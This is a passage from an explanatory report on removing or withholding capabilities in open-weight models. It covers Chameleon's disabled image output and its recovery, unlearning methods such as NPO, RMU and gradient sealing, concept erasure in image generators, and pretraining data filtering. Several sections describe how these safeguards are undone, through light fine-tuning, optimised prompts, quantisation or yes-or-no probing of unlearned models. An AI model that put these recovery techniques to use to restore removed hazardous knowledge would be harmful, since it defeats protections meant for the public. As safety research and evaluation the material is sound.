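The licence also forbids users to help anyone else enable a disabled function, and Meta's acceptable use policy for Chameleon repeats the ban. On a plain reading, Anole broke it. Chern and colleagues published their weights under the Chameleon licence and wrote that their aim was to bring out the model's image generation. They could cite another section of the licence, which lets researchers modify the model and create derivative works for noncommercial purposes, but only if they comply with the rest of the licence. Meta's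 loose wording gives them a better defence. Meta had said it was not releasing image generation, so they could argue that the download contained nothing to enable and that they had to build the function.

There is no public sign that Meta enforced the clause. The same group later presented its follow-up work at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, and published the weights and training code. Under the licence, Meta can end the agreement with a user who breaks it, and that user must then delete the model. This would not remove copies that others had already downloaded from the group.

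The clause delayed recovery by less than two months. It may have deterred a few companies, but they already had little reason to try because the licence barred all commercial use. It probably mainly affected researchers who obeyed it, who went without image generation while those who ignored the clause or interpreted it loosely had it within weeks. The clause may still help Meta show that it had prohibited this use if someone misuses a modified Chameleon and a court has to decide who was responsible.

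### Image output since Chameleon

In August 2026, Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) introduced Muse Glimmer, a more recent open-weight model from Meta that also takes in images and outputs only text. This restriction comes from the model's design. A 2-billion-parameter encoder turns each image into numerical features and passes them to a 28-billion-parameter text decoder. The features are not entries in a codebook that the decoder could also write, and the model has no part that turns its output back into pixels. Outsiders therefore have no dormant image output to recover and would have to teach the model to draw, probably with an effort closer to Nvidia's than to Anole's. Muse Glimmer's Apache 2.0 licence permits commercial use and modification and has no clause about disabled functions.

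This is a much more robust way to release a model without image generation, but developers have to choose it before training, and they give up the single network for text and images that made Chameleon interesting to researchers. Many models that read images have the same design, and Hugging Face's description of Muse Glimmer gives no safety reason for it. People can still get pictures with the model's help, because Muse Glimmer can write code and operate other programs, so a user could connect it to a separate image generator.

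Such generators are now easy to get, including ones that work much as Chameleon did. In November 2026 Nvidia released the weights of Nemotron-Labs-Image-30B-A3B, which generates images one token at a time from a codebook of 196,560 entries, 24 times the size of Chameleon's. Nvidia built it from an existing language model, and it can edit images and combine several reference images into a new one. *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* reports that a larger system built around the generator is competitive with the hosted products GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana Pro on most benchmarks with available comparisons. Other models in that system plan the image and pick the best of up to four attempts, so the result doesn't measure the generator alone.

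Nvidia's NL-Diffusion-Image, released in July, scored 0.90 on GenEval, while the modified Chameleon that Hu and colleagues tested scored just over 0.39. Nvidia left safeguards to users, telling them to add their own content filters, abuse monitoring and access controls.

With these models available, withholding Chameleon's image output no longer protects anyone. Even in June 2024, it was doubtful that releasing it would have added much risk, because the weights of Stable Diffusion, a capable image generator, had been available to download since August 2022. Chameleon's distinctive ability was mixing text and images in one answer, and Meta did not explain in its announcement why that would have added to the danger.

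## Removing knowledge after training

Meta could block Chameleon's image output by masking the tokens used only for images, but a model writes about virology with the same tokens it uses for cooking or law. To remove its knowledge of virology, a developer has to change the weights. Unlearning methods do this with little compute, and the better ones lower a model's score on a forbidden subject almost to the level of guessing. In most tests, though, a little further training restores much of the score.

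### A set to forget and a set to keep

Unlearning is a short round of extra training on two collections of text. The *forget set* represents what the model should lose, for example research papers on dangerous viruses. The *retain set* represents what it should keep, for example ordinary encyclopedia articles. At each step, the training program runs the model on a sample from both sets and computes a *loss*, a number that is lower the closer the model comes to the wanted behaviour. It then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. Most methods add up two losses that pull in opposite directions:

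$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

The first term falls as the model gets worse on the forget set. The second stays low as long as the model's behavior on the retain set doesn't change. The developer chooses the weighting α, and if it is too small, the model loses abilities it should keep, while if it is too large, the unwanted knowledge stays.

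*Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes the ideal result as a model that behaves as if the forget set had never been in its training data. Retraining from scratch without that material would achieve this, but it costs too much, so unlearning methods approximate it. The ideal comes from privacy law, which lets people demand that particular records be deleted. Removing a capability is harder because the forget set is only a sample of the subject, and the model must also lose related knowledge outside that sample.

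The simplest forget loss reverses ordinary training. This method, called *gradient ascent*, lowers the probability of the correct next token in the forget set, where training would normally raise it. Zhang and colleagues found that this soon ruins the whole model. The loss has no minimum, so training keeps pushing just as hard to lower the probability of text the model has already forgotten, and the model ends up producing gibberish.

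Their remedy, *negative preference optimisation* (NPO), uses a loss that levels off:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta} \, \mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to the unwanted answer $y$ after the prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability in the original model, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the forget set. At the start the two probabilities are equal and the logarithm is log 2. As the new probability approaches zero, so does the loss, and training pushes that probability down less strongly. The constant β controls how soon this happens; as β approaches zero, NPO reduces to gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues tested NPO on TOFU, a benchmark of biographies of 200 fictitious authors. NPO could remove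 knowledge of half of the authors with reasonable results, while earlier methods struggled with a tenth.

### Scrambling the model's internal states

NPO changes what a model is likely to write. Another family of methods changes its *activations*, the lists of numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next. The best known is *representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU), from Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*. It uses these two losses:

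$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{forget}}}\left[\frac{1}{n_x} \sum_{t \in x} \left\| M_{\text{new}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u} \right\|^2\right]$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{retain}}}\left[\frac{1}{n_x} \sum_{t \in x} \left\| M_{\text{new}}(t) - M_{\text{old}}(t) \right\|^2\right]$$

In both formulas, $x$ is a passage of text with $n_x$ tokens, and $t$ is one of those tokens. $M_{\text{new}}(t)$ is the activations at one chosen layer of the model being trained, and $M_{\text{old}}(t)$ is the activations at the same layer of a frozen copy of the original model. $\mathbf{u}$ is a random unit vector, drawn once and then kept fixed, and $c$ sets how far along $\mathbf{u}$ the activations should go. The squared double bars denote squared distance.

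The forget loss is therefore lowest when every token of a dangerous passage produces the same meaningless activations, $c\,\mathbf{u}$. Li, Pan and colleagues found that later layers have difficulty processing unusually large activations from an early layer. The retain loss is lowest when harmless text produces the same activations as before unlearning. RMU computes both losses at one layer and updates only that layer and the two before it, which saves memory and time.

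Domenic Rosati and other researchers proposed *representation noising* (RepNoise) in 2024 as a defence against harmful fine-tuning. Like RMU, it alters the activations for forbidden text, but it pushes them towards random noise, while RMU pushes them towards one fixed vector. If the activations carry no information about the subject, later training should have less to build on.

### The WMDP benchmark

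In 2024 researchers outside the large AI companies had no shared way to test whether unlearning worked on dangerous subjects, because the companies kept their tests private. Li, Pan and colleagues published the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry that cost more than $200,000 to write. The questions cover knowledge that precedes or is closely related to what an attacker would need, so that publishing them would not help an attacker. The models tested in the paper are long out of date, but researchers still use WMDP to compare unlearning methods.

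RMU lowered the score of Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, from 63.7 to 31.2 percent on the biology questions and from 44.0 to 28.2 percent on the cybersecurity questions. Guessing would give 25 percent. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell by only one point, from 58.1 to 57.1. Three older methods either left more of the hazardous knowledge or did much more damage to the model's other abilities. Results were similar for two larger models, Yi-34B and Mixtral-8x7B.

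Although the overall loss was small, RMU greatly reduced scores on the MMLU questions about virology and computer security, which cover introductory material that a student might need. One reason was the retain set, which consisted of general Wikipedia text. Li, Pan and colleagues had collected harmless biology and computing texts to use instead, but found that RMU worked better with a retain set unlike the forget set, because the model learned some of what it was supposed to lose from closely related text. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) attributes the damage to the method itself, because RMU disturbs activations indiscriminately, including those that harmful and harmless knowledge share.

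Li, Pan and colleagues also checked whether the model still held knowledge that its answers didn't show. They trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier, to read the correct answer from the model's activations, and it did only slightly better than chance. They took this as a sign that RMU did more than superficially hide the knowledge.

That conclusion looked much weaker later in 2024. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the RMU version of Zephyr on ten examples that contained none of the hazardous material. Its biology score rose from 29.9 to 61.6 percent, compared with 64.4 percent before unlearning. So little training could only bring back what the weights still held, as with the four pictures that restored Chameleon's image output. Li, Pan and colleagues had written that their work did not address relearning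 in open models, and they left that problem to others.

### Erasing a concept from an image generator

Developers of image generators use a similar technique, *concept erasure*, to remove an artist's style, a particular person or nudity. Most of the work concerns *diffusion models*, which turn random noise into a picture step by step. At each step, the network predicts the noise in the current image twice, once with the user's prompt and once with an empty prompt. The difference between the predictions shows how to change the image to better match the prompt.

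Erasure methods can turn this difference around. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, train the network towards this target:

$$\epsilon^* = \epsilon_0(z, t, \varnothing) - \lambda\left[\epsilon_0(z, t, c) - \epsilon_0(z, t, \varnothing)\right]$$

Here $\epsilon_0$ is the original network's noise prediction, $z$ is the unfinished picture, $t$ is the step, $c$ is the prompt naming the concept, and $\varnothing$ is the empty prompt. The term in brackets points towards the concept. The minus sign makes the retrained network move away from the concept when a prompt names it, and λ sets how strongly. ESD, a well-known method from 2023, works similarly. Other methods weaken the connections between words in the prompt and regions of the picture, or calculate new values for those connections without training.

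These methods mainly change the link between words and pictures, so the model may still be able to draw the concept. *VisualErase* (2026) describes an attack that recovers erased concepts without using text. *AEGIS* (2026) finds another weakness in ESD, because pushing a concept towards its opposite can land it among unrelated concepts and leave part of the original information intact.

People who download an image generator often fine-tune it for harmless reasons, such as teaching it to draw their pet. Li, Xiong and colleagues tested whether such fine-tuning brings erased concepts back. They erased nudity, Van Gogh's style and guns from Stable Diffusion 1.5, then fine-tuned each model on four photographs of a dog. The table gives the percentage of test prompts that produced the erased concept before and after one common kind of fine-tuning, for six of the erasure methods they compared.

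| Method | Nudity | Van Gogh's style | Guns |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 44 → 50 | 2 → 8 | 2 → 24 |
| UCE | 28 → 54 | 2 → 2 | 8 → 10 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 52 → 83 | 32 → 40 | 26 → 30 |
| Co-Erasing | 2 → 30 | 2 → 8 | 0 → 14 |
| ResAlign | 12 → 14 | 8 → 10 | 4 → 8 |
| SHACE | 2 → 6 | 0 → 4 | 0 → 6 |

Co-Erasing shows why a test at release is not enough. It was as good as any method at removing nudity, but after the model was fine-tuned on four dog photographs, it produced nudity for 30 percent of the prompts. When the researchers optimised the wording of the prompts to get around the erasure, the model produced nudity for 12 percent of them before fine-tuning and 77 percent afterwards. These figures may be too high, because the detector also counted bare feet, armpits and bellies.

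The two most durable methods are recent. ResAlign (2025) accounts for later fine-tuning while it erases the concept. SHACE, by Li, Xiong and colleagues, first finds the *attention heads* that change least during fine-tuning. (Attention heads are the parts of the network that relate words and image regions to one another.) SHACE then freezes the 30 most stable heads and erases the concept from the rest of the network. The reasoning is that fine-tuning tends to preserve and reuse the stable heads, so a change there would be fragile.

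SHACE's results are better supported than that explanation. With no heads frozen, fine-tuning brought guns back for 34 percent of ordinary prompts. Freezing 30 heads chosen at random, or even the 30 least stable, kept the figure at 4 percent, slightly below SHACE's 6 percent. Choosing stable heads helped against the optimised prompts, but most of that advantage was already there before fine-tuning. The erasure may last because some heads stay frozen, regardless of which ones.

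All these figures measure accidental recovery. Li, Xiong and colleagues write that no method that edits the weights, including SHACE, can guarantee that a concept stays erased if someone deliberately trains the model on pictures of it.

### Reflection's tests on facts

The most thorough recent test of unlearning for language models comes from the AI company Reflection. In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (November 2026), Proud and Fram looked for a method that developers could apply after an evaluation had found a dangerous capability, that would withstand fine-tuning, and that would leave related skills intact. None of the methods they tried met all three requirements. They used facts about geography, films and fiction, and the ability to program in Perl, an older scripting language, as harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge.

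One group of tests changed the form of the question. Proud and Fram trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, to refuse geography questions, and it refused all 159 in the test, such as "What is the capital of Canada?" A weaker model then proposed answers, such as Toronto, Vancouver and Ottawa, and the researchers put each one to Qwen as a yes-or-no question. When the right answer was on the list, Qwen gave it the highest probability of a "yes" 91 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent for the unaltered model. Some of this accuracy came from the weaker model, since its own majority answer was right slightly more often than Qwen's top choice across all the facts. The test also used refusal training, which is not expected to remove knowledge.

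RMU is supposed to remove knowledge, so its results matter more. Proud and Fram ran it on geography facts in 24 configurations. In the eight that edited the deepest layer, the models ranked the right completion first only 47 to 60 percent of the time. When the researchers ranked the same candidates by the probability of a "yes", the models picked the right answer for every fact tested. A developer who tested only the completion format would have concluded that the removal had partly worked, even though the models could still recognise every answer. All 24 configurations also damaged other abilities more than the study allowed.

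### Perl and Bash

Programming is a stricter test than recalling facts because a program either runs or it doesn't. Proud and Fram gave Qwen3-8B 33 Perl problems, had it write four programs for each, and ran all 132. Before unlearning, 94 percent worked. They then applied RMU to all 36 layers at once. The success rate declined slowly for more than 360 training steps and then collapsed, falling from 45.5 percent (60 programs) to 11.4 percent (15 programs) between steps 367 and 373.

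The speed of the collapse makes it hard to stop at the right moment. A developer who looked only at the success rate could also mistake a general breakdown in the model's output for the loss of one skill. In pilot runs, editing one layer degraded Perl gradually, and the failed programs were still recognisable as Perl, but editing all the layers led to replies that broke off early or were empty.

RepNoise was even more abrupt. In all eight runs, a large part of the remaining Perl ability disappeared in a single step, at step 27 or 28. If training continued, performance in Bash, the language of Linux command lines, also fell by 20 to 25 percentage points, exceeding the 10-point limit Proud and Fram had set.

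Automatic stopping did not solve this. In five new runs of RMU on all layers, the program was set to stop once it reached the target for Perl, but in three of them Bash had deteriorated too far by then. Proud and Fram next made Bash half of the retain set's programming examples. In all five further runs, Bash still deteriorated too far before the program reached the Perl target. The two batches ran separately, so the comparison does not show that the extra Bash examples made the problem worse.

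Editing a single layer worked better at first. All five of these runs reached the target without exceeding any limit, while edits to more layers did so in at most two runs out of five. But the target required the model to lose only a little more than half of its Perl performance, and after training on eight examples, all five models regained at least half of what they had lost. Facts about film directors were easier to remove within the limits than Perl was, with at least two of five runs succeeding for every choice of layers.

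Developers often track unlearning by the probability that the model gives to correct answers, because this is much quicker than running programs. Proud and Fram show that this measure can be misleading. At the same drop in probability, models treated with RepNoise had lost 76 to 93 percent of their working Perl, while models treated with NPO had lost only 8 to 15 percent.

### Changes too small to save

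A removal that changes the weights only slightly does less damage to related skills, but saving the model for release can undo it. Training programs usually store each weight in fp32, a 32-bit format, whereas developers usually publish weights in bf16, which takes half the space but is less precise. Because bf16 has only 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next, rounding a weight to bf16 can erase a small change.

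Proud and Fram give the example of a weight of 0.0123. It lies between $2^{-7}$ (about 0.0078) and $2^{-6}$ (about 0.0156), where neighbouring bf16 values are 0.0078 / 128, or about 0.00006, apart. The closest available value is 0.01233, with 0.01227 below it and 0.01239 above. Saving rounds every weight to the nearest value, so any change smaller than half a gap is lost. For a stored weight $w$ and a change $\Delta w$, this happens when

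$$|\Delta w| < 2^{\lfloor \log_2 |w| \rfloor - 8}$$

The brackets mean rounding down. For 0.0123 the logarithm is about −6.3, which rounds down to −7, so the limit is $2^{-15}$, or about 0.00003. If unlearning moved the weight by 0.00001, the saved file contains exactly the old value. A change of 0.0001 survives but is rounded. In general, bf16 discards changes smaller than roughly 0.2 to 0.4 percent of a weight.

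The arithmetic is certain, but it is unclear how often it undoes a real removal. In early runs with gradient ascent and a variant of NPO, the drop in the probability of correct Perl was 2.3 to 7.2 times smaller in the saved bf16 copy than in the model during training. A follow-up with four methods was inconclusive, partly because one of the removals meant for comparison had hardly changed the model.

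Rounding has a clearer effect on recovery. After the gentlest retraining on eight examples, rounding to 16 bits erased 82 percent of the Perl performance the model had regained, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 51 to 107 percent. The interval goes above 100 because a rounded model can score lower than it did before retraining. When the retraining was at least ten times as strong, nearly all the regained performance survived, so rounding offers no real protection against outsiders.

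Some users compress the weights further, often to run a large model on an ordinary computer. Proud and Fram cite earlier research in which reducing a model to 4 bits per weight restored information that unlearning had suppressed, so a removal could fail without anyone trying to reverse it. A developer should therefore test the file it will publish, in the formats people will use, rather than the model as it stood during training.

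### Finding the knowledge first

If removing a model's knowledge of Perl also damages its Bash because the two share weights, one possible remedy is to find and change only the weights that matter solely for Perl. Proud and Fram tried four ways of locating knowledge before removing it, all on facts and concepts in models of at most about 2 billion parameters.

Two of the methods split the weights into components and delete those that seem to hold a fact. On a very small model, mild deletions left the facts in place and stronger ones damaged neighbouring facts or general text. The search sometimes picked the same components for different facts. On Qwen3-1.7B, deletion lowered accuracy on film directors from 90 percent to between 66 and 70 percent before it began to harm other film facts. RMU, which doesn't try to find the facts first, lowered accuracy by about 70 points, but the researchers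 didn't check its side effects at that depth.

The third method, PISCES, edits internal features linked to specific concepts, in this case Harry Potter and the Republic of Ireland. The edited models resisted recovery better than comparable RMU models. Several models with the same edit applied to randomly chosen features also did, so the resistance may come mostly from the kind of edit rather than from which features were edited.

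For the fourth, the researchers reset the table entries through which a small model reads and writes particular names. Recall of the associated facts fell to 6 percent, then rose to between 77 and 82 percent when they copied in the corresponding entries from other models. But the copied entries carry factual associations of their own, so the test doesn't show how much knowledge had remained in the reset model. The method also requires each name to have its own token, and only one of the 307 names the researchers checked had one in Qwen3's vocabulary.

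Proud and Fram conclude that unlearning "cannot carry an open-weight safety case on its own today". Their evidence has limits. Knowledge of pathogens may be easier or harder to separate from harmless biology than Perl is from Bash, and results for models of up to 8 billion parameters may not hold for much larger ones. Some of the experiments were exploratory, and the collapse between steps 367 and 373 comes from a single run. The finding that removals were not durable is better supported than the rest, because Łucki and colleagues had found the same weakness with actual hazardous knowledge.

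### Sealing a model against later learning

Most unlearning methods change how the model answers now but not how quickly it can learn. In *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to slow the learning, including on subjects the model has never learned.

Their method relies on *gates*, units inside each layer that control how much of a signal passes through. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights behind a gate in proportion to its slope, meaning how much the gate's output would change if its input changed slightly. When the input is strongly negative, the slope is almost zero and training hardly changes those weights. The researchers first train a disposable copy of the model on a sample of forbidden material and record which gates become more active. They then return to the original weights and train again with three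 losses: one suppresses forbidden answers, one preserves normal abilities, and one closes the selected gates. In simplified form, the third is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{seal}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(0,\, u - \tau)^2\right]$$

where $u$ is the input to a gate when the model processes forbidden text and $\tau$ is a negative threshold. The loss is zero once the input has fallen below the threshold, and training then stops pushing that gate down.

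The method helped somewhat with small models. The researchers let an attacker fine-tune models on facts about TOFU's fictitious authors, then measured how much of the answers the models could reproduce. With the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, the attacker's best score without seriously damaging the model was 50 percent with no defence, 31 percent with the best competing method and 28 percent with sealing. The defender had not seen the attacker's exact examples, but its own examples concerned the same fictitious authors.

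The protection almost disappeared with the largest model, Qwen3.5-9B. After five rounds of training on examples the defender had not seen, the score was 91 percent without a defence and 93 percent with sealing. Sealing held the score to 45 percent when the defender had the same examples that the attacker later used, but a real developer could rarely count on having them. With Llama 3.1 8B, the attacker's best score was higher against the sealed model (86 percent) than against the undefended one (54 percent).

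Li, Wang and colleagues report better results on WMDP. After 125 training steps on hazardous biology, a sealed Zephyr-7B scored 34.1 percent, against 65.4 percent for the unprotected model. Plain RMU did nearly as well, at 34.8 percent. Łucki and colleagues had reversed RMU with just ten unrelated examples, so the attack in this test was probably too weak to tell the two methods apart. The seal also seems to have been partial, because it reduced the gates' average slope on forbidden text by only about 24 percent. These gate measurements come from a single run on a 2-billion-parameter model.

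### What unlearning is still good for

Unlearning takes very little compute. In the WMDP comparison by Li, Wang and colleagues, each defence took only 80 training updates. If an evaluation reveals a dangerous capability a week before release, the developer can still try unlearning, whereas data filtering would mean retraining the model. Companies that adapt someone else's open-weight model can also use unlearning, even though they had no say in the original training data.

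The case is stronger for hosted models, because users cannot retrain the weights without the provider's help. Li, Pan and colleagues designed RMU mainly for this setting. They point out that a provider that lets customers fine-tune its model can apply unlearning after each customer's training, before deploying the model. They also argue that unlearning protects against cleverly worded prompts better than refusal does. In a small test with an early version of their method, an automated search for such prompts broke the original Yi-34B within 50 steps, while the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500. The test covered only two questions, too few to show that the protection holds generally.

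The damage to virology and computer security also matters for hosted models, since doctors and network defenders use these models. Li, Pan and colleagues propose giving approved users the original model and everyone else the unlearned one. The provider would have to verify who its customers are and what they intend. Reflection's yes-or-no tests suggest that a customer with a short list of possible answers might still get an unlearned model to confirm the right one. This would be more useful for checking a single fact than for working out a long laboratory procedure, because the customer would have to supply possible answers for every step.

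## Keeping a capability out of the training data

A developer that filters its training data must choose what to leave out before it knows what the finished model can do, whereas unlearning starts from a model that already has the capability. But recovering a capability usually takes more training after filtering than after unlearning, with measured differences ranging from 1.5-fold to more than tenfold.

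### From a subject to a filtered dataset

Developers first have to define the unwanted subject precisely enough for a program to recognise it, which they usually do with examples. They collect documents that belong to the subject, such as papers on dangerous viruses, and similar documents that should stay, such as school biology textbooks. They then train a *classifier*, a small model that gives each document a score between 0 and 1, roughly the probability that it belongs to the unwanted subject. If a document scores above a threshold the developers set, a program either removes it or masks the unwanted passages. Pretraining then runs as usual on the remaining data.

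The threshold matters because no classifier is perfect. Suppose a collection has 1,000 documents, of which 50 are about the unwanted subject. In this invented example, three thresholds give these results:

| Threshold | Unwanted documents dropped | Unwanted documents missed | Harmless documents dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 25 | 25 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 49 | 1 | 150 |

At 0.9, the model still trains on half of the unwanted documents. At 0.1, it trains on only one but loses the 150 harmless documents closest to the subject, such as vaccination leaflets and guides to hospital hygiene.

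*Recall* is the share of unwanted documents that the filter catches, and *precision* is the share of dropped documents that really were unwanted. A common way to balance them is to choose the threshold with the highest F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

In the example, F1 is 0.65 at the highest threshold, 0.73 at the middle one (0.5) and 0.39 at the lowest, so this rule gives a threshold of 0.5. But a developer worried about biological weapons may well prefer losing 150 good documents to missing ten bad ones, and F1 doesn't reflect that preference.

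Precision also falls when the subject is rare. If only one document in 1,000 were unwanted, the same classifier at a threshold of 0.5 would still catch 80 percent of them, but about 96 percent of the documents it removed would be harmless.

### Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1

Stability AI publicly changed a filter's threshold in late 2022. Its image generator Stable Diffusion 2.0 learned from LAION-5B, a huge collection of captioned pictures from the web. The developers filtered the collection using a classifier's estimates of how likely each picture was to be pornographic. The *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* gives the threshold as 0.1 and describes it as conservative. The developers trained the model on the filtered pictures for 550,000 steps at 256 by 256 pixels and another 850,000 at 512 by 512.

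The company's founder, Emad Mostaque, told users that it had to block either images of children or pornography, according to Fortune (2022). A model that could draw both could presumably combine them. When some users protested, Mostaque replied that they could fine-tune the model on sexual images themselves, The Decoder reported, so he was not claiming that the removal would stop determined users.

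The filter also made it harder for users to get good pictures of people, an ability the company wanted to keep. At such a low threshold, the classifier had rejected many ordinary photographs. Stability AI wrote in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that it had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset".

Version 2.1 followed within weeks. The developers raised the threshold to 0.98, so the filter dropped only pictures the classifier was almost certain about, and continued training the existing model. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card* lists 220,000 extra steps at the new threshold for the basic model, adding about 16 percent to the original 1.4 million. A version for larger pictures got 55,000 more steps at the old threshold and then 155,000 at the new one. Stability AI wrote that the looser filter still removed adult content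 and made fewer mistakes, but its announcement gives no measurement of how much sexual material version 2.1 could produce.

The documentation does not fully reflect the change. *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1*, the model's page in Microsoft's catalogue, gives the threshold of 0.98 in its introduction, but its section on training data still gives only 0.1. Someone who read only that section would think the strict filter had applied throughout.

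Users also blamed the filter for a loss it had not caused. Version 2.0 no longer responded to requests for pictures in the style of particular artists, and many people assumed that Stability AI had removed those artists' work. Fortune reported that Mostaque attributed the change to how the new version encoded prompts. Changes made for other reasons can also remove a capability, so a developer should compare the new model with the old one before crediting or blaming the filter.

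*Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, 2023) compared Stable Diffusion 2, which was trained on filtered data, with the older version 1.4 plus a safeguard that steers each picture away from inappropriate content during generation. The safeguard reduced such content more than filtering did, and using both worked best. The comparison somewhat favoured the safeguard, because the test covered several kinds of inappropriate content and Stability AI had filtered out only sexual material.

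### Filtering out biological threats

*Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), reports the fullest public test of filtering on a dangerous subject. They trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, one on unfiltered data and the others on data without material related to biological threats. Each model had the same design and trained on 550 billion tokens, so the unfiltered model shows what the others would have been able to do without filtering.

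The filter had two stages. The first searched the training data for key terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents in the biology forget set that accompanies WMDP, the benchmark of hazardous knowledge. This search immediately cleared about 92 percent of the training documents. In the second stage, a classifier could check the rest and keep the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1 percent as much computing as training the model.

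The strictest filter skipped the classifier and dropped every document the search had flagged, which was 8.4 percent of the documents in the main training phase. A weaker filter used the classifier only in the last phase of training, where it cut the share of dropped documents from 9.4 to 5.0 percent. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much rather than too little. They saw no loss in unrelated abilities on standard benchmarks, but warn that removing so much data may have effects those benchmarks don't detect.

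WMDP's multiple-choice questions were easy to game. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent on the biology questions, so O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also built a second test, in which the model rates each possible answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on this test.

*Circuit breaking* is applied after training and, like RMU, disrupts the model's activations on forbidden text. It lowered scores on ordinary multiple-choice questions further than filtering did, but fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia articles quickly undid it. The same fine-tuning left the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology unchanged. When the researchers fine-tuned on the hazardous biology documents instead, the filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, more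 than ten times as much training as the defences added afterwards could withstand.

That is still cheap for an attacker who has the data. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in a footnote to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one such fine-tuning run takes about $50 of computing. O'Brien and colleagues similarly argue that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning can run a few thousand more at little extra cost. They expect the main obstacle to be collecting good data, which may require experts and tens of thousands of dollars, but they did not test this.

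They also trained the model on versions of the hazardous documents rewritten to teach false biology. This did not clearly improve on filtering and often raised the filtered models' scores. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model was more useful because it helped against prompts that contained worked examples and against direct manipulation of the activations.

### Filtering single tokens

A harmless document may contain a few sentences on an unwanted subject. Rathi and Radford (2026) recall in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that the language model GPT-2 learned some French from phrases scattered through English documents. To remove such fragments, a document filter has to discard the useful text around them too. Rathi and Radford instead filtered individual tokens. They tried to remove a model's knowledge of medicine, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject,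 while preserving its knowledge of biology.

They compared two ways of doing this. With *loss masking*, the model still sees the medical tokens as context but is not trained to predict them. *Removal* also replaces each medical token with a blank placeholder, which hides the material completely but leaves gaps in the sentences.

Token filtering needs a classifier that classifies each word in context, since "virus" may refer to a disease or a computer program. Few labelled examples exist for this, so Rathi and Radford made their own with a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks a model's activations into features that people can describe in words. They found 600 medical features in an existing model and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They extended the labels to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one. They trained a small classifier on 8.2 million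 labelled tokens, and it reached an F1 score of 0.89 on web text, compared with 0.81 for a larger general-purpose one.

To compare token and document filtering, the researchers trained models with 521 million parameters at thresholds that removed between 3 and 50 percent of all tokens. When the two methods reduced medical knowledge equally, token filtering did less damage to knowledge of biology. At the threshold used for the largest models, which had 1.8 billion parameters, the filtered models scored about as well as guessing on two medical exams. The models' written answers to health questions were often nonsense, and one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

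After token removal, the study's largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model would with one seven-thousandth of the training compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about one thirtieth. Both methods had a greater effect on larger models, which is encouraging for developers of models much larger than those tested.

The 7,000-fold figure measures how poor the filtered model was at medicine, not how hard the capability was to recover. Rathi and Radford tested recovery separately, by fine-tuning each model on medical papers until it predicted medical text as well as the unfiltered one. The model trained with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens as one treated with RMU, and the one trained with loss masking needed 3 times as many. The one trained with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as many, far below the tenfold advantage in *Deep Ignorance*.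 However, the two studies measured recovery differently. A model can get better at predicting medical papers just by picking up their vocabulary and style, which helps less with answering questions about dangerous viruses, as *Deep Ignorance* required.

A model can learn to refuse questions about a subject even when tokens about that subject were removed from its training data. After the same refusal training, the model trained with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the other requests. The document-filtered model refused harmless requests almost as often as medical ones. However, token filtering made it harder for the model to distinguish between branches of medicine, so a developer could not easily train it to refuse questions about infectious disease while still answering questions about neurology.

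### Filtering and suppression together

Even a well-filtered dataset contains traces of the unwanted subject, and the model may also learn some of it from the other documents. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) therefore used some of the removed documents to push the model away from the subject throughout pretraining. The subject was again medicine, and they removed the most medical documents, up to 20 percent of all tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical quarter of the removed data.

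Gradient ascent tends to ruin a finished model. Here it did limited damage, presumably because ordinary training in between repaired much of it. The table shows how many million tokens of medical papers each model had to be fine-tuned on before it predicted such papers as well as a model of the same size trained on unfiltered data. The RMU models had also been trained on filtered data before RMU was applied.

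| Model size (parameters) | Document filtering | Token filtering | Filtering, then RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
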